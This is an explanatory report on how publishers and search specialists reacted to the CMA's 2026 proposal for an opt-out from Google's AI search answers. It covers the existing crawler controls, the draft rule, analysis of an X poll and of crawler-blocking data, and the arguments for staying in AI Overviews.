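# How publishers and search specialists reacted to Google's January 2026 plan for an AI search opt-out

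## What was announced on 28 January 2026

On 28 January 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, proposed a rule that would let any website keep its content out of the AI-written answers in Google Search and still appear among the ordinary links. Google said in a statement the same day that it was "exploring" such a control. At the time, a site could leave the AI answers only by damaging or giving up its ordinary listing on Google, which according to the CMA handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK.

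Websites have long let Google copy their pages in return for visitors, whom they turn into income through advertising, subscriptions or sales. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), the introduction to the proposals, describes how this exchange has changed since Google put AI answers into Search, with publishers getting fewer visits and able to see little of how Google uses their pages. An opt-out alone would not restore the old exchange, because Google can still answer the same questions from other people's pages. Both announcements were provisional. The rule became binding only on 3 June 2026, with the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), and Google began testing a switch for site owners the same month, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

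### From web page to AI answer

Google Search works in three stages. The first is crawling, in which a program named Googlebot visits web pages and downloads their text, images and video. It finds most new pages by following links from pages already on Google's list. The second is indexing, in which Google's systems analyse what each page is about, group it with near-duplicates, choose one page to represent the group, and may store the result in a large database called the index. The third is serving. When someone types a query, the systems search the index for matching pages and rank them using hundreds of factors, which can include the person's location, language and device. Google does not charge site owners for any of this, and it does not accept money to crawl a site more often or rank it higher.

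The user sees a list of links, usually with a line or two of text under each. Google takes that text, called a snippet, from the page itself. Snippets help people decide whether to click, and they matter a good deal to the dispute because Google tied its AI answers to the same settings that control snippets.

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places at or near the top of the results page. It starts from the same index. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, describes a technique called query fan-out, which runs several related searches instead of one. A question about replacing a gas boiler might set off separate searches on prices, grants and noise. The system then passes the retrieved material to a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which writes an answer with links to supporting pages. Basing a model's answer on retrieved pages in this way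 is called grounding. Google told the CMA that it trains these models to follow the retrieved snippets and links closely, according to the regulator's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the consultation paper that contains the draft rule.

A page can appear in an AI Overview if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it with a snippet, so sites in ordinary search are included in the AI answers by default. Google produces an Overview only when its systems determine that one would add something to the ordinary results.

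The draft rule depends on the difference between training and grounding. Training happens before anyone asks a question, when a developer uses large amounts of text to set the model's internal parameters. Grounding happens afresh with each query. Google told the CMA that a model relying on training alone would often be out of date and prone to invention. A site that withdraws from grounding therefore removes its current text from the answer, but users still get an answer if other pages in the index cover the same subject.

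AI Mode is Google's conversational search page. People use it for questions that might once have taken several searches, such as product comparisons, and can ask follow-up questions. Like AI Overviews, it may use query fan-out, but the models and techniques can differ, so the two may give different answers and links for the same query. Their layouts also differ, which matters to a site considering opting out. An AI Overview normally appears above a list of ordinary links, which would still include the site, while AI Mode replaces that list with a written answer.

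### The controls a site already had

The bluntest control was robots.txt, a text file in which a site tells crawlers what they may visit. Blocking Googlebot kept a site's pages from feeding AI Overviews, but it also kept Google from reading them for ordinary search. Google's guide still named this as the control for site owners, explaining that AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". Few businesses could follow that advice. The CMA analysed data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Google's Discover feed together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. One publisher projected internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year.

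A noindex tag in a page's code lets Googlebot visit the page but keeps it out of Search entirely. The loss is the same as with robots.txt, but it applies page by page. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* warns that if a site also blocks the page in robots.txt, Googlebot can't read the tag and so can't obey it.

The nearest thing to an opt-out was the nosnippet tag, which keeps a page's link in the ordinary results but removes the text and any video preview beneath it, and prevents Google from using the page as a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode. (Google's documentation has covered AI Mode since March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025).) The page then appears as a bare link among competitors that still have their descriptions. The CMA thought the tag would probably also hurt a page's ranking,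 and cited Google research in which a display much like the nosnippet one cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

The 45% figure calls for caution because Google published it in a February 2019 blog post seeking changes to the EU's copyright directive, and so had a reason to show that snippets were valuable to publishers. The display Google tested only broadly matched what nosnippet produces, and AI Overviews did not yet exist. Still, the figure is Google's own, and in the present dispute it is evidence against Google's older controls. Even if the true loss were now half as large, a site that depends on advertising would need a very good reason to accept it.

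Two finer settings reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. With max-snippet, a site can cap the number of characters that Google may show, which also limits how much of the page can go into an AI answer. A site that chose 100 characters would keep a short description under its link and give the AI features little text to use. But it could not set different limits for the ordinary result and the Overview. The data-nosnippet attribute marks passages on a page that Google should leave out of snippets. With either setting, Google can still use most structured data, the labelled facts that a site supplies for search engines, such as the details of a recipe. Changes take effect only after Google crawls the page again, which can take from several days to several months.

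Google-Extended did not affect a site's standing in Search, but it did not keep the site's content out of AI Overviews either. It is a label that a site can address in robots.txt to keep its content out of the training of future Gemini models, and out of grounding in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers. Google explains that it is not a separate crawler, and that Google's existing crawlers still fetch the pages. Publishers told the CMA that they could not work out which products it covered. Google had already reworded the description in April 2025 after feedback from publishers, but it added a separate page to explain the setting only on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

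So a site could leave Search, stay in it with a worse listing, or withhold its content from Google's AI products outside Search. No setting removed a site's content only from AI Overviews.

### Google's statement

Google responded to the CMA with a five-paragraph blog post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, by Ron Eden, a principal in product management. Eden called the subject complex because it affects both how people find information and how websites get found. He went through the existing tools: robots.txt, the controls for image previews and for Featured Snippets (extracts that Google displays prominently in its results), and Google-Extended. He then wrote that Google was "now exploring updates to our controls" so that sites could "specifically opt out of Search generative AI features".

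Eden's use of the word "specifically" was a concession, because Google's guide for site owners had treated AI as an inseparable part of Search and Eden was now writing about a way to separate them, at least from the site owner's side. Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* treated the post as an admission that the older controls left a gap. It also stressed how little Google had committed to. Eden gave no date or technical details, did not say which countries a control would cover, and did not promise that one would come.

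Eden wrote that a new control must be "simple and scalable" for website owners and must not break Search in a way that gives people "a fragmented or confusing experience". The stated goal was to keep Search helpful for people who want information quickly while giving websites the right tools. The post ended with optimism about finding a path forward but did not explain what would count as fragmentation. Google may only want to avoid results pages that behave oddly from one query to the next. But if many large sites left, the AI answers would lose good sources, and Google might call that fragmentation too. On that broader reading, the condition about fragmentation would count against any opt-out that many sites used.

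Engineering was probably not the main obstacle, because Google had told the CMA that it could feasibly build a control to stop Search from grounding its AI answers in a site's content. Google seems to have been "exploring" what form the control should take and on what terms to offer it. The phrase "simple and scalable" may suggest a single switch for a whole site, while the regulator wanted publishers to be able to choose page by page.

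### The power behind the CMA's proposal

The CMA could propose binding terms because it had designated Google as having strategic market status (SMS) in general search. Its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, lists the designation date as 10 October 2025. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a firm can receive this status only if its turnover exceeds £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA must also find that the firm's market power in some digital activity is substantial and likely to last, and that its position there is strategically significant. The CMA opened its investigation of Google in January 2025 and found that the company had held over 90% of traditional general search in the UK for at least 15 years.

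Designation allows the CMA to write conduct requirements, which are binding rules for the designated firm in the designated activity. It imposes no duties by itself and does not mean that the firm has done anything wrong. Each requirement must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. Before imposing one, the CMA must consult the public. It must also show that the requirement is proportionate, which includes showing that it would work and that no equally effective rule would burden the firm less. The January package contained the first requirements that the CMA had proposed under the Act.

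The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI. The draft rule still reached those two products because it covered their use of content collected by Googlebot. The CMA reasoned that websites have no realistic choice but to admit Googlebot, and that Google then uses what it collects in products far beyond search results. Competitors that want the same material don't have a search engine that publishers depend on. The CMA also cited an internal randomised trial by Google in which clicks to websites fell when an AI Overview appeared, but it redacted the size of the fall.

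### What the draft rule required

The draft defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web to people in the UK who use Google's search services. This definition includes a plumber with a website as well as a national newspaper.

The CMA's draft centred on a duty to give publishers "effective controls". These had to let a publisher withhold content from both training and grounding outside Search, but only from grounding inside it. Some publishers had also asked for control over fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model with further examples. Google objected that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information and does not create a substitute for anyone's website. It added that the same tuned models help it to understand queries and rank pages, so an opt-out might accidentally lower a site's position in the ordinary results. The CMA provisionally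 limited the Search controls to grounding, so Google could still use a site's pages to tune the models that write its AI answers, even if the site had opted out of those answers.

The CMA expected the new control to work by directory and by page. A directory setting could cover a whole site or one part of it, such as the articles behind a paywall. A page setting would suit a publisher that wanted to withdraw an article Google kept summarising wrongly, or the type of page where a summary gives readers the least reason to click. These details were in the interpretative notes, not the rule itself, and Google could depart from the notes if it showed that another method complied. In the notes, the CMA also asked for a definition of scope that named no products, so that the control would cover future AI features as Google released them.

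Other clauses dealt with retaliation. Google could not keep or introduce ranking signals "whose purpose is to downrank" content that a publisher had opted out. It also could not present that content differently in ordinary results, so the content would keep its snippets, which it would lose under nosnippet. The ban on downranking covered only intentional demotion, and the CMA accepted that Google might be unable to prevent every indirect effect of the control on its ranking systems. A publisher whose traffic fell after opting out might find it hard to tell whether the drop was a side effect or a deliberate penalty.

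The draft also barred Google from getting round a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere, and the CMA gave the example of paying a third party to scrape an opted-out site. The draft made an exception for open-source datasets whose makers had obtained the material legally. It did not stop Google from grounding an answer on a different site that reported the same facts and had not opted out. How much this matters to a publisher of original investigations may depend on how quickly others rewrite its stories.

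The draft would require Google to tell publishers how often their content appeared in AI answers, how often people clicked, and what share of appearances led to a click. Google had been including these figures in the general totals in Search Console, its free dashboard for site owners. It had also said that clicks from pages with AI Overviews were of higher quality, meaning that visitors were likely to spend more time on the site. Publishers had replied that they could not check this, so the draft also called for information on click quality. It did not require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several publishers had wanted these, but the CMA doubted that they could do much with them and asked for more evidence. This doubt is a little surprising, because the two features treat ordinary links so differently.

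Under the final proposal, on attribution, Google would have to take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give users a clear way to reach any page that contributed significantly to an answer. The CMA would make allowance for user experience, design and diversity of sources. Google would also have to explain how it measures the factual accuracy of its AI answers. The CMA hoped the opt-out would indirectly improve attribution, since Google would have more reason to credit publishers well if they could opt out. It did not propose a separate complaints procedure for publishers whose work an Overview had garbled, but they would be able to withdraw the page.

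Alongside the publisher rule, the CMA proposed requirements on fair ranking of search results, choice screens that would make it easier to switch search engines, and the portability of users' search data.

The CMA's consultation ran from 28 January 2026 to 5pm on 25 February. Publishers' groups began asking for more on the first day, including separate crawlers for search and AI, Charlotte Tobitt reported in the trade title Press Gazette (*Google 'exploring updates' to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews*, 2026). The draft did not require Google to pay publishers. The regulator said in a blog post on the package, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms for publishers' content.

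## The Search Engine Roundtable poll: 33% would block Google

Search specialists were divided on the day of the announcements, before anyone outside Google knew what a control would look like. Barry Schwartz, who owns a web consultancy in New York and reports on Google for the search industry, asked X users that day, "Would you block Google from using your content for AI Overviews and AI Mode?" He published the results the next morning in *Poll* (2026) on his blog, Search Engine Roundtable. Just over 350 people had voted, and about a third said they would block Google.

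| Answer | Share of all votes | Approximate votes | Share of those who had decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, I'd block Google | 33.2% | 116 | 44% |
| No, I wouldn't block | 41.9% | 147 | 56% |
| I am not sure yet | 24.9% | 87 | – |

The counts in the table assume exactly 350 votes, because Schwartz gave the total only as "over 350". Among the roughly 263 decided voters, 44% would block Google, so the two sides were closer than they look from the 33% alone. About 31 votes separated them, far fewer than the 87 undecided. If 60 of the undecided voters had later chosen to block Google, blocking would have had a majority of all votes.

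Sites are included by default, so undecided owners would stay in. The poll therefore suggests that at most 33% of respondents would opt out on the first day a control was available, and about 67% would stay in. Opt-outs would reach 33% only if everyone who voted yes followed through.

Schwartz did not say that ordinary rankings would be safe, so voters who feared for them had a reason to vote no. The CMA's draft rule would have largely removed that reason. But he also described Google as "using your content" without mentioning the links that a site would lose from the AI answers. Asking "Would you give up your links in AI Overviews?" might well have drawn fewer yes votes. He also asked about AI Overviews and AI Mode together, though a site owner could sensibly want to stay in AI Overviews and leave AI Mode, which has no list of ordinary links to fall back on.

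Voters had less than a day to consider the plan, and Google had said only that it was "exploring updates to our controls". Schwartz told his readers that the UK regulator had "forced" Google to make this statement, which was premature because the CMA had only opened a consultation. Some voters may also have thought that an opt-out was already settled.

### What 350 votes can show

If the voters had been a random sample of search specialists, the poll's 95% margin of error would be 4.9 percentage points. This is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p = 0.332 is the share who would block Google and n = 350 is the number of voters. The true share among all search specialists would then probably be between 28% and 38%.

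The 8.7-point lead of "no" over "yes" is less certain, because a lead has a wider margin of error than a single share. A sample that happens to include too many "no" voters will tend to include too few "yes" voters, and both errors widen the gap. For two answers to the same question, the margin on the difference is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n), which here gives 9.0 points. The lead falls just inside that margin, so the vote is compatible with a tie among specialists as a whole. With about 380 votes and the same percentages, the lead would have fallen just outside it. The reported count of "over 350" doesn't rule that out, so it would be unwise to rely much on either result.

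These calculations account only for random sampling error, but the poll didn't use a random sample. The voters were people who follow Schwartz or came across his post, and who cared enough to answer. X did not check whether they ran a website. A fairly modest difference in eagerness to vote could have changed the result a lot. The poll would have shown 33% if only 20% of search specialists wanted to block Google but were twice as likely to vote as everyone else, or if 50% wanted to block it but were half as likely to vote.

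Schwartz wrote that he wished the poll "had more results". Four times as many votes would have halved the margin of error, but the sample would have been no more representative, because the votes would still have come from his followers.

His followers are also SEO specialists, paid by clients and employers to get sites found, so they have a professional reason to dislike any setting that makes a site less visible. Other website owners, such as recipe bloggers, might have voted very differently. In the same day's round-up of search news, Schwartz returned to a complaint about "Frankenstein" recipes, which Google's AI stitches together from several sources, to the dismay of the bloggers who wrote the originals.

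The poll counted every vote equally, so a consultant with forty clients had the same say as the owner of a hobby blog. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of websites would block Google, still less that Google would lose a third of the pages it uses to build its answers. If the voters who would block Google all ran small sites on well-covered subjects, users might never notice that those sites were missing from the answers.

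Two earlier polls on X show how much such results can differ. In May 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2025), the search marketer Joe Youngblood asked how people felt about AI Mode replacing search in the near future. Of 276 voters, 45% chose "Scared out of my mind", 35% chose "Meh", 15% were excited and 5% were "kind of ok". Another specialist then ran her own poll on AI Mode, and Schwartz wrote in an update that her results looked "pretty different". The difference may have come from the wording or from who follows each pollster. Either would be a reason for caution about January's vote, which was only slightly larger than Youngblood's and which nobody seems to have repeated with a different audience.

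Still, the vote is evidence that newspapers with a legal grievance were not the only ones who wanted to opt out. More than a hundred people, most of whom presumably work to make sites visible on Google, said they would give up a place in its most prominent feature without knowing the terms.

### "Only", "most" and "publishers"

Schwartz reported the same numbers in three places on 29 January, and each gave a different impression. The headline on his blog was that 33% "Will Block" Google's AI search experience, while the daily recap on Search Engine Roundtable had "Only 33% of you". The word "only" implies that he or his readers had expected more, but there was no earlier figure to compare it with. Someone who expected search specialists never to turn down exposure could as easily have written "as many as 33%". The words "of you" were more exact than anything in the headlines because they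 limited the result to his own audience.

Schwartz's third account, *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI-generative features*, appeared on Search Engine Land, a trade site to which he contributes. In it he explained that he had put the question to "the SEO community", though the headline referred to publishers. Most readers would take a headline about publishers and Google to be about news and magazine companies, and Schwartz had no way to tell how many of those had voted, if any. The word might just be defensible in the CMA's broad sense, since some of the voters no doubt have websites.

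Schwartz also wrote in the article that "most" voters would not opt out. "No" was the most popular answer, but neither "no", at 41.9%, nor "yes", at 33.2%, had a majority. He had used "most" just as loosely in May 2025, when he put "Most SEOs Are Scared" above a result of 45%.

Both January headlines also changed "would" to "will". The difference matters because the voters had answered a hypothetical question about a choice that did not yet exist, and "will" makes their answers sound like plans.

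The body of Schwartz's Search Engine Land article was more careful than its headline. He pointed out that Google had offered no mechanism for opting out, so nobody knew how hard it would be. He expected more sites to opt out if the process was easy. He thought the true number would remain unknown until the mechanism was available, and he advised site owners to test the effect of opting out when they could.

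The opt-out turned out to be easy to use. Google's *Search generative AI control* explains that site owners can choose in their Search Console settings whether to include their site's links and content in the AI features. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, quoted the head of one British publishing company as saying that "everyone is holding off" until they know how many clicks they would lose, which suggests that effort was not the main obstacle for January's undecided voters. At least one specialist has taken Schwartz's advice to test. Shepard (2026), in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, withdrew a single site for 28 days and estimated that the AI features had supplied about 21% of its clicks from Google Search, the kind of figure that voters did not have in January.

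### The 79% of news sites that block AI crawlers

In the same article, Schwartz quoted a much higher figure from *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026). Published a week before the poll, it reported that 79% of almost 100 leading news sites in the UK and US were blocking at least one crawler used for AI training. Comparing this with the poll's 33% doesn't show that search specialists are far more relaxed about AI than the news business, because the two figures measure very different things.

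The count came from BuzzStream, a company that sells software for digital public relations. For BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, its researcher took the 50 news sites with the most traffic in each country, removed duplicates, and read each site's robots.txt file for instructions to 11 AI crawlers and related labels. Six of these concern training. A site entered the 79% if it refused any one of the six, so a site that had turned away a single minor crawler counted the same as one that had turned away all of them. The figures for individual names were lower:

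| Name in robots.txt | Whose AI it concerns | Share of sites that block it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl, a free archive that many AI developers use | 75% |
| Anthropic-ai | Anthropic (an older name) | 72% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 69% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 62% |
| Applebot-Extended | Apple | 61% |
| Google-Extended | Google | 46% |

BuzzStream's count is much firmer evidence about the sites on its list than a vote on X. BuzzStream looked at every site, so there is no sampling error, and it recorded decisions that publishers had actually taken. Its weakness is that an instruction in robots.txt may not stop crawlers. They can ignore it, and Tobitt reported that Anthony Katsur, chief executive of the advertising industry's technical body IAB Tech Lab, told a London event in January that his organisation had found many typing errors and faulty settings in publishers' files. The 79%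 is therefore a better measure of how many sites have refused crawlers than of how many have kept them out.

The blocks BuzzStream counted also differ from the one the poll asked about. BuzzStream did not count blocks on Googlebot, and the one Google entry on its list, Google-Extended, does not control AI Overviews. A news site could therefore block all six training user agents on the list and still appear in Google's AI answers.

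Harry Clarkson-Bennett, the SEO director of The Telegraph, told BuzzStream that publishers block AI companies because there is "almost no value exchange", as the chatbots send few readers and their makers won't pay. Publishers therefore lose very little traffic by blocking GPTBot, but by leaving AI Overviews they would lose links at the top of a results page that they depend on for much of their audience.

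A publisher can, without contradiction, block AI crawlers and hesitate to opt out of Google's AI search. The Daily Mail is on Tobitt's list of large sites that had blocked every AI crawler in the count. Yet according to Abu-Fadel, the Mail's director of ecommerce, Carly Steven, argued at an industry event in October 2026 that it still mattered to be present where users are.

BuzzStream found that 46% of sites blocked Google-Extended, which is a better comparison with the poll than the 79% that blocked at least one training crawler. The 79% includes all the sites that blocked Google-Extended, so about 33 sites in every 100 blocked another company's training crawler but not Google-Extended. Clarkson-Bennett suspected that publishers are "a little kinder with Google" because they get more from it. BuzzStream's researcher thought they might also be nervous about blocking anything with Google's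 name on it while their search traffic was already shrinking.

Both explanations are plausible, but confusion may have played a part, because publishers told the CMA they could not work out what Google-Extended covered. BuzzStream also found that 58% of US sites blocked Google-Extended, compared with 29% of UK sites, and could not explain the gap. If British news sites are more reluctant to block Google even when Search is unaffected, fewer may use a British opt-out than one would expect from the 79%.

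The blocking rate also depends on which sites are counted. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from IPTC, the body that sets technical standards for news media, reports that 29.9% of publishers block Google-Extended, well below BuzzStream's figure for the largest sites. Blocking of AI crawlers in general seems to have grown since February 2024, when Press Gazette found that 61 of 106 leading UK and US news sites (58%) blocked at least one, though the two lists of sites were not identical.

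### Polls since the control arrived

Schwartz predicted "many reports" on how many sites were opting out. Such reports are easy to produce for AI crawlers because anyone can read a site's robots.txt file. The new setting is in Search Console, where only the site's managers and Google can see it. Outsiders can only check whether a site still appears in AI answers, and it may be missing for other reasons. This makes opinion surveys more useful, but no public poll appears to have repeated Schwartz's question since Google began testing the control in June 2026.

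The European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July, with replies due by 28 August, as part of an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. According to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the Commission asked whether publishers would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked for their views on changes Google had announced in May, including combining AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. Reuters had seen the questions but did not report any answers or the number of recipients.

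The second part of the Commission's question is more valuable because a bare "no" could come from a publisher that is happy to appear in AI answers or from one that feels unable to leave, and Schwartz's poll didn't let voters say which. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, argued that an opt-out gives publishers little control if they can't realistically use it without losing traffic. On that view, a low figure for intended use would count against Google's remedy.

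Even so, the replies will need careful reading, because publishers know their answers could help decide the investigation, and those who want stronger measures have a reason to describe the opt-out as unusable. Many were also still answering a hypothetical question. Dunn noted in *Are Publishers Actually Opting Out of Google's AI Search?* that Google completed the control's rollout only on 31 August, three days after the deadline.

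On 6 June, three days after Google launched the control, a team of SEO strategists at Digital Applied (2026) reused the January figures in a guide to whether brands should use it. Near the top, beside the launch date, the guide gives the share of "SEOs choosing to stay in" as 41.9%, against 33.2% "opting out". The source line mentions a poll of more than 350 people, but the guide omits the poll's date and the quarter of respondents who were undecided. Those people voted before the control was available, so none of them could yet have used it to opt out.

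## Search specialists' case for staying in AI answers

Most of the search specialists who publicly explained why a site should stay gave the same reason, that people would still see AI answers, but with a competitor's pages in them. That probably explains many of the "no" votes in January's poll, which made up 42% of the total, though Schwartz did not ask voters why. Nick LeRoy, an independent SEO consultant, gave the fullest version of the argument in Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature* in June 2026, a week after Google announced its control. He wrote that people would still plan vacations if the travel site Expedia opted out tomorrow, and still research credit cards if the personal finance site NerdWallet did, because Google would "simply surface someone else in its place".

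The argument has three premises:

1. Google goes on showing AI answers to the same people after a site has left.
2. Google can fill the gap with other pages that serve those people about as well.
3. A place in the answer is worth having, even if few people click on it.

A site that opts out of Google's AI answers regains few readers if Google keeps showing the answers and can replace it with another source. If appearing in the answers was also valuable to the site, it has given that up for nothing, which is why LeRoy called the opt-out a trap.

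### The commentators and their interests

Rahul Jain, chief executive of Noble, wrote on LinkedIn during the CMA's consultation that opting out would "hurt most publishers more than it helps", because it removes a site from where people are looking without protecting it. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reported his view and noted that Noble sells services to help brands appear in AI answers.

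Staff at WebFX, a large American SEO agency, made a similar argument in interviews with their colleague Macy Storm for *How Will Control Over AI Overviews Impact Businesses* (Storm, 2026). Sarah Berry said that if a major publisher left, another would "gladly take their spot". She also thought the outcome would depend on the industry and on how many sites left, a condition that LeRoy's argument did not include. Dan Shaffer expected Google to be the only winner, since it could answer any later complaint with "You could've opted out".

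Matt Southern, the news writer who pointed out in Search Engine Journal in January how little Google had promised, was more reserved. He thought the usefulness of any control would depend on the form Google gave it. That week's *SEO Pulse*, also from Search Engine Journal, raised the more basic question of whether a site that opted out would lose its links in the AI answers or only stop supplying their text. The case for staying is much weaker if sites can opt out and keep their links. Google settled the question in June by announcing that sites opting out would get no traffic or impressions from its AI features.

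Other people in the trade welcomed the idea. On 28 January, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Exploring Ways To Allow Sites To Opt Out Of AI Overviews* (2026), Schwartz looked forward to site owners having more control and complained that Google had considered other methods before but "went with the least helpful option". When Google later changed its wording from "exploring" to "developing", Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* called it big news for owners unhappy about feeding AI answers. An agency post, SEO Sherpa's *Google Letting Sites Opt Out of AI Search Is Not a Feature*, asked what sites were getting in return for their content if users no longer clicked. These are reasons to want the choice, but they don't show whether a site would gain by using it. After the CMA's ruling, Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail, who led the News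 Media Association until May, went further and told Press Gazette that publishers "should be looking to exercise" their right to opt out.

Nearly everyone who argued for staying in AI answers earns money from online visibility. Semrush, which sells search marketing software, owns Search Engine Land, which republished LeRoy's column from his own website. Search Engine Land says it did not ask him to mention Semrush. LeRoy advises companies on search and AI, and WebFX would presumably lose work if its clients stopped caring about AI answers. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check its premises rather than rely on how many people repeat it.

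Two competition scholars without such a business accept much the same premises. Cohen and Davies (2026), in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, think it implausible that people will start browsing past the Overview because some publishers have left it, so they expect publishers to stay in. (Davies worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022.) A shorter version of their case, published by Wolters Kluwer as *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help*, describes the decision as a Hobson's choice. But they think the harm to publishers comes from an answer that keeps readers on Google's own page, and that "Whose data Google can use in AI Overview is beside the point". They therefore see LeRoy's reason for staying in as a reason to think the CMA chose the wrong remedy.

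### How often the AI answer appears

Google will almost always still show an AI Overview when one site opts out. But a large study released in April 2026 shows that for some kinds of query, there is usually no Overview for a site to be left out of.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues assembled 11,500 queries for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). Of these, 5,000 came from a collection of real searches, and the rest included shopping queries, requests for local services, debate questions and complicated questions from Reddit. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they sent each query to Google through a service that imitated a mobile phone in Newark, New Jersey, and recorded the first page of ordinary results and any Overview. They also put the queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbot models, with access to Google Search. A separate test later that month covered trending topics.

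| Type of query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Complicated questions from Reddit | 94.6% |
| Questions about a type of product | 92% |
| Product comparisons | 88.2% |
| Real searches of all kinds | 51.5% |
| Local services | 48.8% |
| Product keywords | 17.4% |
| Trending topics | 8.1% |

LeRoy's examples come from the top of this table. Someone choosing a credit card is likely to ask a question or compare products, and Google will probably answer with an Overview. Breaking news is at the bottom. Google showed Overviews for only 4.8% of queries that had been trending for five days or less, and for 12.7% of older ones. A news site that left AI Overviews in December 2025 would have lost little on breaking stories. The 4.8% figure may have risen since, because Google has begun to place some of its Top Stories links inside Overviews.

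The premise is also weaker if many sites leave together. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Google as saying that Overviews appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If most of the good sources on a subject withdrew, Google might show fewer Overviews on it.

It isn't clear how strict this standard is in practice. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won, and the Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one reported a win for Paul, and that was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. A shortage of good sources may therefore not be enough to stop an Overview from appearing.

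### How easily Google can replace a source

Google constantly changes the sources of its AI answers, even when no site has left. Grossman and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the total number of distinct pages in both. A score of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. When the researchers ran the same query twice at the same moment, on the same type of device and from the same city, the two Overviews scored 0.66 on average. Each had about nine sources, so roughly two of the nine differed. Ordinary search results were steadier, at 0.78.

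The Overview and the ordinary results for the same query had an average score of only 0.18, meaning the two lists shared two or three pages. The researchers compared individual pages, so some of the other pages may have come from the same sites. But an audit of 55,393 queries by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026), compared whole domains and found that nearly 30% of those cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results. Google therefore has plenty of other sites to draw on, including many that it ranks lower.

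Popularity gives publishers only limited protection, since one of the 1,000 most popular websites was the top source for 40.0% of queries in Overviews, compared with 52.7% in ordinary results. In February 2026, Google suggested a similar shift, with referrals going to "more disparate" sources, including some emerging news outlets, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Google has an interest in describing some publishers' losses as other publishers' gains, but the citation data are broadly consistent with its suggestion.

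LeRoy is almost certainly right about pages such as generic travel guides, which are very easy to replace. Hundreds of sites explain when to visit Lisbon and how to get into the city from the airport, so a reader of an AI Overview would not notice if one of them opted out.

An exclusive report is harder to replace, but only until others repeat its facts. The Decoder pointed out in June that Google can build answers from Reddit, Wikipedia, forums and SEO pages, all of which cite or rephrase publishers, and judged that quality might slip a little without changing how most people search. Google seldom shows an Overview in the first days, when the story is hardest to replace, and by the time one becomes more likely, the rewrites are in the index. A newspaper that withholds the original may therefore keep very little from Google's readers.

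The premise is weakest for material that others can't easily restate, such as a consumer magazine's laboratory tests or a specialist database that changes every day. It may also be weak for small subjects. If only one local newspaper attends the planning committee and nobody rewrites its reports, Google has no substitute for them.

Replacement also gets harder as more sites leave. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best publishers block first and the remaining material gets worse. It cites evidence that about 25% of the 1,000 most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. This supports Berry's condition about numbers, since LeRoy's argument works if Expedia leaves alone but is much weaker if the whole travel trade leaves together. However, a travel site whose rivals left could take their places in the answers.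 That would give it more reason to stay, so a mass departure is unlikely to happen by itself.

### Sites that block Google-Extended

Grossman and colleagues also found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary Search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even though that setting does not control AI Overviews. A site owner might conclude that Google penalises any refusal, or that opting out of one AI use will make a site less visible everywhere.

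The researchers list 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and the New York Times. All of them block Google-Extended, so Google seems to have honoured the setting for Gemini. Each still appeared in Overviews for at least 20 queries.

For Overviews, the researchers took every page that at least one of the three systems had retrieved for a query and estimated how the chance of a citation varied with the type of site. They compared pages within the same query and adjusted for each site's popularity band and subject category. Sites that block Google-Extended still did significantly worse in Overviews than in ordinary results.

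That doesn't show that blocking caused the difference, because the sites that block are unusual in other ways. A publisher that objects to AI training may well also use a paywall, or have set max-snippet or nosnippet, which do limit what an Overview can take from a page. The adjustments described above would not account for this, since a large newspaper with a paywall and tight snippet limits could fall into the same popularity band and subject category as one with neither. Causation could also run the other way, if sites that were already getting little from Google's AI were more willing to block it.

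Also, no one observed the same site before and after it changed the setting. The researchers call their analysis descriptive and limited to a single point in time. A better test would follow sites as they added or removed the block and compare them with similar sites that changed nothing.

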